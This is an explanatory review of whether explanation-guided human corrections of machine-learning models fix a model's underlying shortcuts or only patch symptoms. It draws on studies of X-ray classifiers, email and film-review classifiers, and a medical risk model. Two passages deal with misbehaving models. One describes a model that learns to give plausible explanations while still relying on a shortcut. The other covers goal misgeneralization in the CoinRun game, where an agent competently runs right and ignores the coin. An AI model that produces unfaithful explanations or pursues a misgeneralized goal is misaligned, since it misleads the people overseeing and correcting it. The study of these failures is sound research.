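# Whether Explanation-Guided Human Corrections Fix Causes or Patch Symptoms

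## How people correct a model through its explanations, and what counts as fixing a cause

Explanation-guided correction is a way of repairing a machine-learning model. A person looks at an explanation, which is any display of what one of the model's decisions depended on. If they disagree with it, they specify a change to the model, such as ignoring a particular word or using the lung instead of the corner of the X-ray. Researchers first tried this on programs that sort email, and have since tried it on image classifiers, medical risk scores, game-playing agents, robots and language models. The method is appealing because it lets people who know the subject but cannot program put their knowledge into a model. Checking whether the repair works is harder than it looks, because a model can stop making the mistakes somebody noticed while their cause remains.

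### How a classifier learns, and what a shortcut is

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and not spam. Developers train it on examples paired with the correct answers, called labels. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match most of the labels. Developers then measure accuracy on a test set, a share of the examples held back from training. They usually choose this set at random, so it contains the same patterns as the training examples, including accidental ones.

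Many different rules can fit one set of examples. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task by using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location. This one learned to use location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance once the layout changed. All three rules score well on test pictures that share the training layout, so no number of such pictures can show which rule the network learned.

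Location in that example is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Grass is a shortcut for "cow" if the training photos show cows in fields.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking patients by hospital alone therefore gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled images from those two systems. (AUC is the chance that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one; guessing gives 0.5.) A network trained on the pool scored 0.931 on held-out images from the same two systems, but 0.815 on images from the third, in Indiana. A separate network correctly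 identified the source of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray. Models for detecting COVID-19 showed the same weakness two years later, losing half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*).

Indiana served here as a shift test, a test on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. The main argument for looking at explanations is that ordinary test scores miss what Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, call "right for the wrong reasons" bugs. An explanation that highlights the metal token reveals the problem before the model is run on the Indiana data.

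### The correction loop

*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2022) describes explanatory debugging as the earliest framework of this kind. Its prototype, EluciDebug, sorted email using a simple statistical model that adds up the evidence from each word. The screen showed which words pushed a message towards "work" or "personal" and how strongly, and the user could turn a word's influence up or down. Without such a display, a user could tell the system that a colleague's message about baseball was personal, but could not control which words the system used.

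Later systems keep the same loop, in which the model produces an output, software displays an explanation of it, a person responds to the explanation, and a program or a developer uses that response to change the model. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop into a debugging session, in which the person works through a batch of outputs, and an update step.

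Teso and colleagues use a loan application to illustrate several forms an explanation can take. One form scores the inputs (salary counted for approval, age against). For images, the equivalent is a saliency map, an overlay showing which regions a given method identifies as most influential on the output. An explanation can also be a similar past applicant, a rule such as "approve if salary is above 50,000 and age above 24", or a set of scores for concepts, which are human-named properties like "high earner" that a model represents or that its designers make it use.

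Most of these methods explain one decision at a time, so correction is slow and depends heavily on luck. Idahl and colleagues removed every negative sentence containing the word "movie" from a set of film reviews, so that the word became a sign of praise. A language model trained on the rest dropped to 47.5% accuracy on test sentences containing "movie", no better than chance. Those sentences made up under 3.3% of the data, so someone who read explanations at random would mostly see sensible ones.

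Once a person has objected to something, there are at least six ways to act on the objection:

- Overriding one output. The person replaces the answer in the case at hand, and the model stays as it was.
- Editing a weight or a rule. If the number on the screen is the number the model computes with, changing it changes every decision that uses it. Some systems instead lay the edited rule over the model's outputs and leave the model underneath alone.
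- Deleting an input feature. Developers strip the offending word, measurement or image region from the data and train again.
- Adding training examples. Copies of old examples with the suspect cue altered and the label kept make the cue less predictive, whatever kind of model learns from them.
- Penalising the explanation during training. An extra term in the training objective makes it costly for the explanation to put weight where the person said it should not.
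- Ablating an internal feature. Ablation means switching off part of a model's input or internal representation; here developers switch off something the model has learned, and sometimes retrain the remainder.

These differ greatly in reach, and the person giving feedback often cannot tell which one will result. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) surveyed such work on text in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* and found no study that tested which technique suits which task or model.

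### Causes, symptoms and the depth of a fix

A cause-level fix removes the dependence that produces an error, so unseen errors of the same kind also disappear. A symptom patch removes the observed errors or improves the explanation, but leaves that dependence in place.

The words "or improves the explanation" matter because an explanation can become more plausible, and so look like a success, without gaining fidelity. Plausibility is how closely an explanation matches what people think the reasons should be. Fidelity, which many authors call "faithfulness", is how accurately it describes what the decision depended on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a separate text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. Its output will read well, but there is no guarantee that it describes the model. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the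 worst kind for a judge who relies on it to understand a prediction of reoffending.

When training rewards a model for explanations that match a person's markings, the model can learn to match them without changing its behaviour. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) warns that a model may learn to produce plausible explanations while still using the shortcut. Measuring the fidelity of the explanations doesn't settle the matter, because researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly and have to use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions drawn from those proxies vary across tasks and models. A saliency map that has moved from the token to the lung is a reason to run a behavioural test, which is still needed to check whether the model has stopped using the shortcut.

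"Cause" is also a relative term. The pneumonia network's errors in Indiana have a cause in the data, where one hospital's patients were far sicker than the other's. They have a cause in the learned dependence, the parameters that tie the look of a Mount Sinai image to a diagnosis. And they have a cause in the training objective, which counts any cue as good if it reduces errors on the examples supplied. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the most common objective for classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. (They add the network's architecture and the optimisation method as further sources of the preference for some rules over others.)

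A fix at one of these depths can be a patch at another. Suppose an engineer ablates whatever in the network responds to hospital markings, and this removes the network's dependence on them. When the hospital retrains on the same archive the next year, the dependence returns because the data still contain the correlation that produced it.

Zech and colleagues show how changing the training data can repair a model. They drew groups of 20,000 patients that differed only in how pneumonia cases were split between two hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the trained network scored 0.899 on held-out images from those hospitals and 0.641 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, it scored 0.739 and 0.732. The gap nearly closed, though the Indiana figures are rough because they rest on only 39 pneumonia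 cases. Even this repair leaves the training objective unchanged, so the network would exploit the next accidental correlation in the data just as readily.

How deep a correction must go depends on whether the model will be retrained. Removing the learned dependence is enough for a model that will never be retrained, but most models in use do get retrained.

### A worked example

A hypothetical learner, much simpler than a neural network, checks how often each cue agrees with the label in the training data, uses the single best cue, and ignores the others. It has three cues for a disease. In training, the true sign of the disease agrees with the label 80% of the time, a hospital tag in the corner of the image 95%, and the border that a certain scanner leaves around its images 93%. In deployment at other hospitals, the sign still agrees 80% of the time, but the tag and the border agree 50%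 of the time, so they are useless.

| Correction | Cue in use | Accuracy in training conditions | Accuracy in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tag | 95% | 50% |
| Ten errors overridden | Tag | 95% on new images | 50% |
| Tag deleted | Border | 93% | 50% |
| Tag and border deleted | True sign | 80% | 80% |

Someone who reviews 1,000 images from the training hospitals will come across 50 errors. Overriding ten of them changes only those ten, so 40 remain, and the next 1,000 images will bring 50 more.

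Deleting the tag is a much better correction, and as much as one could ask of the person making it. The tag was a shortcut, the learner has stopped using it, and it will no longer appear in explanations. But in deployment the learner still gets 500 of every 1,000 images wrong, because it now relies on the border instead. The correction is a cause-level fix for reliance on the tag, but only a patch for the problem that matters, which is reliance on marks that hospitals leave on images.

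Only the correction in the last row helps. It raises accuracy in deployment by 30 points but lowers accuracy in training conditions, the usual measure, by 15. A team that chose among these versions by ordinary test score would therefore ship the uncorrected one. Dembinsky and colleagues make the same point about real networks. When a test contains the same shortcut as the training data, using the shortcut still raises the score, so a lower score on that test need not count against a correction.

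Deleting both the tag and the border worked because the model had no other shortcuts left. If another artefact had agreed with the label 85% of the time, the model would again have used an artefact instead of the sign. Another option is to keep all three cues and add training images until the tag and the border agree with the label only half the time, and the model would then use the sign. This repairs the data, but it too covers only the artefacts someone thought of.

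Real networks blend many cues instead of using one, so their switches from cue to cue are partial and the numbers less clean.

### Four tests for a correction

The table suggests what to ask of any claimed correction.

Testing the model on new data of the same kind, which nobody inspected during the correction, will reveal an override, because accuracy rises to 100% on the ten reviewed cases but does not change on new ones. The same test shows whether the correction made other predictions worse. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warn of "local decision pitfalls", where improvements to individual predictions combine to make the model worse overall. The test cannot reveal a shortcut, however, for the reason shown by the stars and moons example.

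Showing that a correction fixed the cause requires a shift test. If the result is 50% both before and after the tag is removed, the model does not rely on the tag. Experimenters can use data from a new place, as Zech and colleagues did, or plant a shortcut themselves and then scramble it. However, the model may never have learned the planted shortcut, in which case the correction removed nothing. To check that the model learned it, Idahl and colleagues recommend first confirming that a model trained on the doctored data does substantially worse on the original data.

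An improvement after a correction may not come from the human input. Developers usually also retrain the model, add examples or put a new term into the objective, and any of these may change accuracy regardless of what the person said. A control can test for this by replacing the human input with irrelevant input, such as a random image region instead of the one the expert marked, and keeping everything else the same. In the worked example, deleting a useless third artefact leaves the scores at 95% and 50%, so the gain in the last row does come from knowing what to delete. If random markings had done as well as the expert's, the model might still be better, but the expert's knowledge would not be the reason.

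The check for substitute shortcuts exists because a shift test can be too narrow. Suppose testers scramble the tag but not the border, which still agrees with the label 93% of the time. The uncorrected learner scores 50% on this test, and the learner without the tag scores 93%. The correction appears to have worked, but the learner has only switched to the border, so the higher score is worth nothing in deployment. Testers have to break each cue they can think of, separately and together.

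Real networks often replace one shortcut with another when corrected. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built pictures of city cars and country cars in which the background and an object beside the car each matched the type of car 95% of the time in training and 50% at test. An ordinarily trained network lost 14.6 points of accuracy when the background didn't match the car and 11.3 when the object didn't. After they retrained it with a method that uses background labels to counter the background shortcut, the loss from a mismatched background shrank to 4.2 points, but the loss from a mismatched object grew to 26.9. When both cues were mismatched, the loss fell only from 68.5 points to 56.5. All three other label-based methods they tried also strengthened the shortcut that had no labels. When given labels for both shortcuts, the methods reduced both. These corrections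 came from labels, not from people responding to explanations, but a person who objects to the one cue an explanation shows is in much the same position as a method with labels for one cue.

Sometimes the substitutes are too many to list. Geirhos and colleagues describe an Amazon hiring tool biased towards men, where removing applicants' names would not have helped because the names of women's colleges also indicated gender. In the X-rays of Zech and colleagues, the metal token was the conspicuous clue to the hospital. But when they divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Training the network to ignore the token would still have left it able to identify the hospital from most of the image.

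### The person in the loop

All four tests examine the model after the person has responded, but the response itself can be mistaken. People may tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking (automation bias) or trust a system more than its performance warrants (overtrust). Explanations can worsen both problems. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite experiments in which more detailed explanations led users to agree with wrong predictions.

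The worked example shows why this matters more for shortcuts than for ordinary errors. In the training hospitals, the tag gives the right answer in 950 of 1,000 cases, so nearly every explanation that exposes the tag accompanies a correct diagnosis. The reviewer then has to object to a model that has just given the right answer. Someone who reads explanations only when the answer looks wrong will see the tag 50 times, each time with an error that seems unrelated to how the model gets the other 950 right.

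### When the shortcut is a goal

Some models act instead of classifying. In reinforcement learning, developers let an agent try actions in an environment and adjust it so that it more often takes actions that lead to reward. A shortcut learned this way can become something like a wrong aim. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the experimenters moved it, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

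This is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training. The agent did not lack capability, or it would have run into an enemy or got stuck. The reward was not badly written either, since it was given only for getting the coin. "Go right" was like the hospital tag, and it agreed with the intended goal 100% of the time in training.

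Varying the training levels greatly reduced the problem, even when the coin was placed at random in just 2% of them. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. Mazes required more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the upper right corner of a maze, and it kept using location as a guide until they spread the cheese over quite a large region.

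The CoinRun experiments also show how an explanation can lead a person to correct the wrong part of a model. The agent had a policy that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic's estimates were high at the wall that ends each level, whether or not a coin was in view, and a saliency map of the critic highlighted the wall at least as strongly as the coin. This suggested that the agent had learned to go to the wall, so the experimenters tested the idea by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. The map showed what the critic's estimates responded to, but the policy depended on something else. Someone who responded to the map by telling the agent to stop valuing walls would have been correcting the critic, which does not choose the moves.

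## Users who edited the words a text classifier relied on

Explanation-guided correction is easiest to try on simple text classifiers because anyone can read the inputs. Some of these classifiers also store a separate number for each word, so changing that number directly changes how much the classifier relies on the word. Even with these classifiers, two user studies had conflicting results. In 2015, people who edited the words an email sorter used got a more accurate sorter than people who could only label messages. In 2019, machine-learning practitioners who deleted words from a film-review classifier raised the score they were monitoring, but the classifier did no better on reviews they had not seen.

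### EluciDebug

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested the email-sorting prototype EluciDebug. It runs on a multinomial naive Bayes classifier, which compares how probable a message's words would be in each folder. For each folder, the program multiplies the folder's share of the training messages by one probability for every word in the message:

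score(folder) = share of messages in folder × Pr(word 1 | folder) × Pr(word 2 | folder) × …

The folder with the higher score wins. Each word's probability comes from counting:

Pr(word | folder) = (*p* + *F*) / (sum of all *p* + sum of all *F*)

*F* is how often the word occurs in that folder's training messages. *p* is a small constant, usually 1, that keeps a single word new to the folder from making the whole product zero.

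User corrections work by changing *p*. In an invented example, each folder's training messages contain 40 counted words from a list of ten, and "stanley", as in the Stanley Cup, occurs three times in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. Its probabilities are 4/50 and 1/50, so every "stanley" in a new message multiplies the odds of hockey by 4. A user who thinks the word deserves more weight drags its hockey bar upwards. If that raises *p* from 1 to 5, the hockey probability becomes 8/54, and each occurrence now multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The edit has the same effect as adding four occurrences of "stanley" to the hockey folder. The software also rescales *p* as the user labels more messages, because the growing counts would otherwise outweigh the edit.

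Users saw a cloud of the words behind each prediction and a bar chart of every word in the classifier's vocabulary. They could drag bars, add or delete words, and undo any of these edits, and arrows showed how each edit had changed the predictions. The bars show the model's actual numbers, so there is little doubt that they represent the model faithfully, which is rare among the systems people have tried to correct.

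The experiment had 77 participants, none with more than introductory programming experience. They sorted messages about hockey and baseball from 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of online discussion posts from the 1990s. The classifier started with five labelled messages per folder, and another 1,185 were unsorted. Forty participants used the full program for half an hour. The 37 in the control group used a version without explanations or word editing, and could improve the classifier only by filing messages in the right folder.

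Kulesza and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. Precision is the share of messages placed in a folder that belong there, and recall is the share of messages belonging there that the classifier finds. The editing group's classifiers averaged an F1 of 0.85, and the control group's averaged 0.77. The editing group also needed less effort, labelling 47 messages on average against the control group's 182, and each of its actions raised F1 about twice as much.

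The comparison is uneven because the editors' classifiers used more words than the control group's. EluciDebug starts with only the ten words most informative about the folder, to keep the screen readable. The control group's classifiers stayed at ten, while the editors added 34.5 words on average and removed 8.2, which left them with about 36. When Kulesza and colleagues recalculated the results with every word from the labelled messages, the order reversed, with 0.94 for the control group and 0.87 for the editors.

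That second analysis used people's labels and ignored their word edits. An ordinary classifier with a full vocabulary, given only the editors' labels, did about as well (0.87) as the restricted classifier did with both their labels and their edits (0.85). So word editing in this experiment mostly made up for a short word list. The editors still had an advantage per action, since the control group never led after an equal number of actions in either analysis. That advantage may be what matters to someone with only five minutes and ten labelled emails.

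The editors also understood the classifier better, scoring 15.8 out of 24 against 10.4 for the other group on a test about why it would sort short messages the way it did. About three quarters of the difference came from words the classifier used even though they had no obvious link to the topic (6.8 out of 8 against 2.8). But the editors could see a chart of the important words during the test, so part of their lead came from reading the chart. Few people in either group realised that folder size also affected the predictions.

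The hockey and baseball posts used for scoring came from the same newsgroups as the training posts, so the study did not test the classifier under distribution shift. EluciDebug also treated the sender's name as a word. A participant could therefore have added the name of a regular hockey poster, which would have improved the score but been useless on posts from anywhere else.

### How good are ordinary people's words?

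*End-User Feature Labeling* (Das, Moore and colleagues, 2013) examined people's word choices more directly. It gave 43 people with no background in machine learning 24 newsgroup posts, six each about computers, things for sale, medicine and space. Participants had twelve minutes to highlight any text that would help a computer label future posts, and averaged 32 highlights each. The benchmark was an "oracle", a program that used the labels of the entire collection to pick the most predictive words for each topic, which no real user could do.

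Ten oracle words per topic raised a naive Bayes classifier's F1, averaged over topics, from 0.643 to 0.817. Participants' words helped less, and in some cases F1 was about 10% lower than with oracle words. They still improved every method trained only on labelled posts, provided the method could use all the highlights, including phrases that were new to it.

Methods that also learned from unlabelled posts were more sensitive to the quality of the words they were given. One of them did worse with participants' words than a standard classifier that ignored them. Another scored 0.823 with oracle words but came last with participants' words, because it had no other source of guidance. The same human input could therefore improve or harm a model, depending on the algorithm.

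The oracle is a questionable ideal, though. Its top word for medicine was "writes", which none of the 43 participants chose. Newsgroup programs often began a reply with a line such as "so-and-so writes", so the word probably reflected how people in that group quoted each other, and was very likely a shortcut in this report's terms. Participants chose words that were closer in meaning to the topics than the oracle's were, according to a database of common-sense associations. Leaving out "writes" lowers accuracy on posts from the same newsgroups, but it might well have been the better choice for medical text from elsewhere, which Das and colleagues did not test.

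### Deleting words from a sentiment classifier

The phrase "local decision pitfalls" comes from the 2019 study, Wu, Weld and Heer's *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*. Its 25 participants were students and researchers who had taken a machine-learning course or built models themselves. The model classified film reviews as positive or negative. It was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each learn from a random part of the data and then vote, and it initially used about 6,460 words and short phrases.

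Each participant judged the 56 most informative words one at a time. The screen showed the word, ten snippets of reviews containing it, and the model's F1 scores with and without the word. If the participant called the word irrelevant, the software deleted it and retrained the model before showing the next one.

Wu and colleagues divided the reviews into a training set of 400, a development set of 100 that produced the scores on the screen, and a test set of 2,500 that they kept hidden until the end. They needed a third set, beyond the usual two, because anyone who keeps choosing whichever version scores higher on a set of reviews is fitting the model to those reviews, even if the algorithm never trains on them.

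Mean F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development set but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on the test set. A participant who saw only the development score would have concluded that about 17 minutes of editing had raised F1 by four points.

The fall on the test set was not statistically significant (p = 0.230), so the safe conclusion is that the edits did not help. It would be too strong to say that they did harm. (The paper's figures don't quite fit together here. It gives the standard deviation of the changes as 0.019, which with 25 people would put the 95% confidence interval for the mean entirely below zero, yet it reports an interval that includes zero.)

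Luck alone can raise the score on one set of reviews and not the other. When the software recommended keeping or deleting a word, the two scores on the screen typically differed by four or five points, which is only a handful of changed answers among 100 reviews. One word out of 6,460 can seldom matter that much, and a random forest gives slightly different answers every time it is retrained, so much of the difference was probably noise. If two versions of the model are equally good and one happens to do better on these 100 reviews, choosing it raises only the visible score. Over 56 such choices, the luck accumulates in the development score but doesn't carry over to new reviews. This is overfitting, as when an algorithm memorises quirks of its training data, except that here a person makes the final choice.

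Yet participants did not follow the score closely. Wu and colleagues fitted a formula to their decisions:

log-odds of "relevant" = −1.667 + 1.099 × score difference + 3.270 × word strength − 0.054 × (score difference × word strength)

Word strength is how far from neutral a dictionary rates the word, positive or negative, and is a proxy for what a person already believes about it. The last term was too small to distinguish from zero. If 1 is the top of both scales, a neutral word with the best possible score has a 36% chance of surviving, while an emotionally strong word with no score advantage has an 83% chance. Even with the worst possible score, a strong word has a 64% chance.

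A separate experiment with 100 crowd workers produced a very similar formula. The experimenters invented the model's scores so that they could, for example, tell people that including "amazing" would cut the score from 94 to 52. Prior belief again had about three times the weight of the score.

The practitioners deleted 28.3 words on average, and 14.2 of those deletions matched the score. About 13 would have matched by chance if they had ignored the score, so the four-point rise on the development set is a little surprising. A slight tendency to follow the score, repeated 56 times, is the most likely explanation, but the paper doesn't settle it. Wu and colleagues also found nothing that distinguished participants whose models improved from those whose models got worse. Even the successful participants' test scores rose and fell along the way.

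Deleting a word also removed less than it seemed to, because phrases containing that word stayed on the list. If a participant deleted "great", the model could still use "great film", much as the learner in the earlier worked example switched to the scanner border after losing the hospital tag.

### 97,200 simulated sessions

To test whether the result depended on their set-up, Wu and colleagues replaced the people with a program. This simulated user proposed changes one at a time and accepted or rejected each by a rule based on word strength alone, the development score alone, or a mix of the two in the proportions measured in the practitioners. It either deleted words, replaced words with longer phrases that contained them, or worked on the worst-classified document until the model classified it correctly. Each session continued until the simulated user had rejected 1,000 changes in a row,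 so fatigue cannot explain a poor outcome.

They combined these three rules and three strategies with three datasets (film reviews, tweets and spam), three data sizes, three learning algorithms and four strengths of regularisation, a setting that discourages a model from fitting noise. Repeating each combination 100 times gave 97,200 runs. No rule or strategy reliably raised or lowered test scores. Acting only on belief was no worse than acting only on the score, and mixing the two was no better, although the researchers had predicted an improvement.

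There were exceptions:

- With 500 labelled examples (400 for training and 100 for development), editing helped. With 1,000 it made no difference, and with 5,000 it did harm.
- Film reviews showed a small gain (p = 0.044), while tweets and spam both showed losses.
- Under extremely strong regularisation, editing improved models that were still poor afterwards.
- In a pilot with only five training examples, editing helped models that were close to guessing.
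- Logistic regression, the simplest of the three algorithms, got worse. The other two showed no reliable change.

With this many runs, even very small effects reach significance, so the direction of these results is more informative than their p-values. The human study used film reviews and 500 labelled examples per person, the two conditions where the simulation tended to show a benefit. The simulated users therefore don't reproduce the human result exactly, but they do support the broader claim that this kind of editing achieves little on a reasonable amount of data. Adding labelled data affected the final score much more than any of the editing did.

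Wu and colleagues claim only that choosing words for a two-way text classifier did not help, not that interactive machine learning fails. Their dictionary rates words without context, so "Oscar" counts as neutral even in film reviews. Participants had no stake in the model and might have watched the score more closely if the model had been their own. They saw a score and some snippets but nothing about how the model worked, and the software applied every deletion they made. Wu and colleagues accept that better explanations could have led to better edits, and cite EluciDebug as a case where scores generally rose as people gave more feedback.

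### Removing what the user merely repeats

People who see a model's output before correcting it may partly repeat that information in their corrections. In *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) proposed subtracting the repeated information. Their model predicted star ratings from reviews of kitchen products, using 824 words and word pairs and only 500 training reviews. Participants moved sliders to give the probability that each of 70 words was relevant to the rating. The sliders started at zero for one group and at the model's estimates for the other.

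The model's relevance estimate for the word "best" was 0.89, and people who saw that figure answered 0.90 on average. If the software treats a person's answer as new evidence, it multiplies the two sets of odds and arrives at about 0.99, even though the answer may have added almost no information.

Daee and colleagues assumed that people combine what they see with what they know by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, and worked backwards. If *m* is the model's estimate and *u* is the user's answer, the strength of the user's own evidence is

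[*u* / (1 − *u*)] / [*m* / (1 − *m*)]

For "best" this comes to 1.1, where 1 means no new information. For "recommend", which the model rated at 0.16 and people at 0.74, it is about 15. The first answer therefore has little effect on the correction, and the second has a large one.

Of 48 recruits, 45 gave usable answers. Without feedback, the model's mean squared error on 4,649 test reviews was 1.835. Using the feedback as given reduced the error to 1.749 in the group that started from zero and 1.744 in the group that saw the estimates. The correction reduced the second group's error to 1.705 and improved the result for all 22 people in that group.

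The improvement is real but modest, and it may not come entirely from undoing repetition. Ten of the 22 said they had paid little attention to the model's estimates, and the correction helped them too, though less on average. Daee and colleagues did not apply the same formula to the group that never saw the estimates. If it had also helped that group, the explanation would have to be more general than people repeating the estimates they saw. They also tested only one round of feedback, whereas the problem in the 2019 study built up over 56 rounds. They concede that real people don't follow Bayes' theorem, as the formula assumes. Someone who anchors on a slider's starting position, for example, violates that assumption.

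### Why the results differ

One more experiment helps explain the disagreement because it tested a classifier on text from a different source than its training data. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction of any classifier by fitting a simple weighted list of words to the classifier's behaviour near that input. The classifier in the experiment distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94.0% accuracy, largely by relying on message headers and authors' names. On 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%, not far above chance. A version that the researchers cleaned by hand scored lower on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

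They then asked crowd workers to mark the words that the classifier should not use, showing each worker ten posts with ten highlighted words apiece. The researchers deleted the marked words, retrained the classifier and showed the new explanations to other workers, for three rounds in all. Later workers therefore had a chance to catch whatever had replaced the deleted words. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers didn't know that the pages existed. The process took under eleven minutes per classifier and removed about 200 words. The experiment did not compare these deletions with random ones, so removing any words might have produced some of the gain. However, the workers agreed strongly on what to delete, and 174 of the 200 words were each chosen by at least half of them.

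| Study | Labelled training examples | What people could do | Where the final score came from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues | 10 at the start | Add, delete and reweight words; label messages | Same newsgroups | Ahead of labelling alone with short word lists, behind it with all words |
| Das and colleagues | 24 | Mark words as signs of a topic | Same newsgroups | Better with some algorithms, worse with others |
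| Wu and colleagues | 400 | Delete words | Same collection of film reviews | No gain |
| Daee and colleagues | 500 | Rate the relevance of words | Same collection of product reviews | Small gain |
| *Why Should I Trust You?* | A newsgroup collection | Delete words | Web pages from other sources | Gain |

The two main studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Kulesza and colleagues compared people who edited words with people who labelled messages, and gave both groups a restricted classifier. Wu and colleagues compared a classifier before and after editing. Kulesza and colleagues' 2015 study also found that an unedited classifier with a full vocabulary, rather than the ten-word limit, did at least as well as an edited one. On that reading, the two studies' results are fairly close.

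The amount of training data matters too. With ten messages, a person who knows that "goalie" means hockey can supply information the classifier cannot yet have learned. With thousands, the classifier has usually learned it already. The simulations fit this pattern, moving from gain to loss as the data grew. But data size doesn't explain everything, because Daee and colleagues obtained a gain with 500 reviews while Wu and colleagues obtained none with 400 on a similar task. The most notable differences are that Daee's participants never saw a running score and that the software weighed their answers as evidence.

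In the EluciDebug experiment, the right answer was the newsgroup a post came from, regardless of participants' preferences. Its success there therefore can't be attributed to people being the authority on how to sort their own email, though that may apply to the product its designers had in mind. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) did test a personal task, in which 37 non-programmers built their own moderation filters. Prompting a language model worked better than labelling examples or writing rules, but people found it hard to refine their filters step by step with any of the three.

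Reweighting words may well change a classifier less drastically than deleting them, but no one has isolated its effect. EluciDebug's users added nearly twice as many words as they reweighted, and Kulesza and colleagues did not report how much each kind of edit contributed. Wu and colleagues left reweighting out because earlier research had found that people are bad at choosing numerical weights. Deletion clearly can work on its own, since the crowd workers made no other kind of edit.

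The choice of evaluation data explains the most. Wu and colleagues point out that EluciDebug had no development set, so its users may have fitted their edits to the same messages used to calculate their final score. This objection is fair, though a list of about 36 words leaves little room to overfit a thousand messages. A larger problem also affects Wu and colleagues' own study. Its test reviews came from the same collection as its training reviews, so deleting a true shortcut would have lowered the test score, just as the newsgroup score fell from 94.0% to 88.6% when the researchers cleaned the religion classifier.

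The 2019 result is good evidence that people cannot tune a working classifier by hand, but it doesn't show whether they can repair a faulty one. Nobody had established that the film-review model relied on a shortcut. The crowd workers, by contrast, had a classifier with an obvious fault, and they knew that an author's name is no guide to what a text is about, which the classifier could not have learned from its training data.

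### Word-level correction since 2025

In the models above, each word has a weight or an entry in a list that a person can change. A neural network doesn't, so some researchers switch off its internal features, and others train it to attend to words that people have marked, known as rationales. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) found that highly informative rationales were not likely to help a model classify the text correctly, so a person can correctly identify the words that matter without improving the model's answers. The sentiment study had a similar result with a very different kind of model.

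In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had people adjust the list of words that a classifier treated as most relevant to a text's topic. Participants judged that the system was becoming more accurate over time, but it was simulated and never changed in response to their edits. The experiment therefore cannot show whether such edits generalise.

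## Doctors and lay users who edited risk curves, rules and concepts

As in EluciDebug, people have directly edited models that use medical measurements, written rules and named concepts. In each case, the explanation is either the model itself or a step that every prediction must pass through. An edit can still be factually wrong or affect fewer cases than the editor expects.

### The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

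*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method the project tested produced readable rules, including one that said asthma lowers the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their risk.

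Neural networks were the project's most accurate models, and they had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team could have dealt with it, for instance by retraining them without asthmatics, but rejected the networks because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind they contained. It chose logistic regression, a weighted sum of the patient's features, in which someone could change the asthma weight.

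Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible readable model on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 features. A generalized additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + pair terms

β₀ is a baseline, x₁ might be the patient's age, and f₁ is the curve that turns age into a risk score. Each pair term, such as age with cancer, scores a combination of two features, and this model had ten of them. A total score *s* corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). The model's AUC on test patients was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, so being readable cost it nothing in accuracy.

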